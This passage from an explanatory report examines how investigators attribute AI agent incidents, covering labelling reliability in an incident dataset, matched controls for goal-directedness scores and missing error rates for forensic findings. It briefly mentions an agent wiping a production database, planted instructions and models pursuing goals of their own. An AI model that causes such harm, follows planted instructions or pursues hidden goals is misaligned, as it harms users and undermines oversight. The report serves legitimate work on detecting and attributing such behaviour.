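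The labels are fairly reliable. Two language models from different companies labelled the incidents independently, and a third settled their disagreements on 134 incidents. Wang and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 across the six things the models labelled. The third model also did a blind relabelling of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, which gave 0.70 for the root cause and 0.68 for whether there was an attacker. This wasn't a fully independent check, because that model had settled the earlier disagreements. One of the researchers read 30 incidents and agreed with the root cause and attacker labels in all of them.

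MEG might appear to pass a test on the matched controls for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues require that an agent be unable to cause the harm in a control. MEG is zero for any outcome that an agent can't affect, so the score for wiping the production database would be zero in every valid control. The score could be positive in the incident version, where running the tests wipes the records. The agent is trying to fix the same bug in both versions, so the difference in score would come from the shared database.

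The sessions are also short, with a median of 3 to 12 turns depending on the model, while the Mythos 5 transcript has 1,881 actions. The replications are based on public reports, not the companies' original logs, so they can't show how well a measure works on real logs, with their gaps and clutter. When another model blindly reconstructed 11 incidents, its results matched the original replications on whether the harm recurred in only 6. ROGUE-AI could therefore provide a useful first test of whether a measure raises false alarms on accidents and detects planted instructions, but it can't validate a finding that a model had its own goal.

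### Published error rates

No one appears to have published error rates for inverse planning, the agent-or-device test, MEG or the newer scores when applied to real logs of AI agent incidents. The existing accuracy figures come from simulated pedestrians, grids and similar settings where researchers knew the answer. An investigator therefore has no measured values to replace the 5% and 90%.

This matters outside research because findings may have to withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists evidentiary standards and how to communicate uncertainty among the field's open problems. A lawyer for the developer could fairly ask how often the measure misclassifies a bug as a goal, and the expert could not give a figure.

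*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports error figures for a related task, in which language models diagnosed 50 failed benchmark runs. People had already labelled the first consequential error in each run, using categories that cover faults in the model, the surrounding software, the environment and the grader. The median run record was 286,000 tokens long.

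Claude Opus 4.8 got an F1 score of 0.471 out of 1 on its first reading. When the researchers prompted it to look for evidence it hadn't yet examined, the score rose to 0.608. When they just asked it to reconsider, the score rose only to 0.479. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either prompt. Raj and colleagues argue that the models tend to settle on a plausible diagnosis before reading enough of the record.

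These were failed tests rather than incidents, and the models weren't measuring goal-directedness. But investigators already use language models to read logs too long for people, so these errors can enter an investigation before anyone calculates a score. The study also shows that testing against known causes is feasible. Researchers could apply the goal-directedness measures to the same 50 records, although failed benchmark runs would include few human attacks and probably no models with goals of their own.
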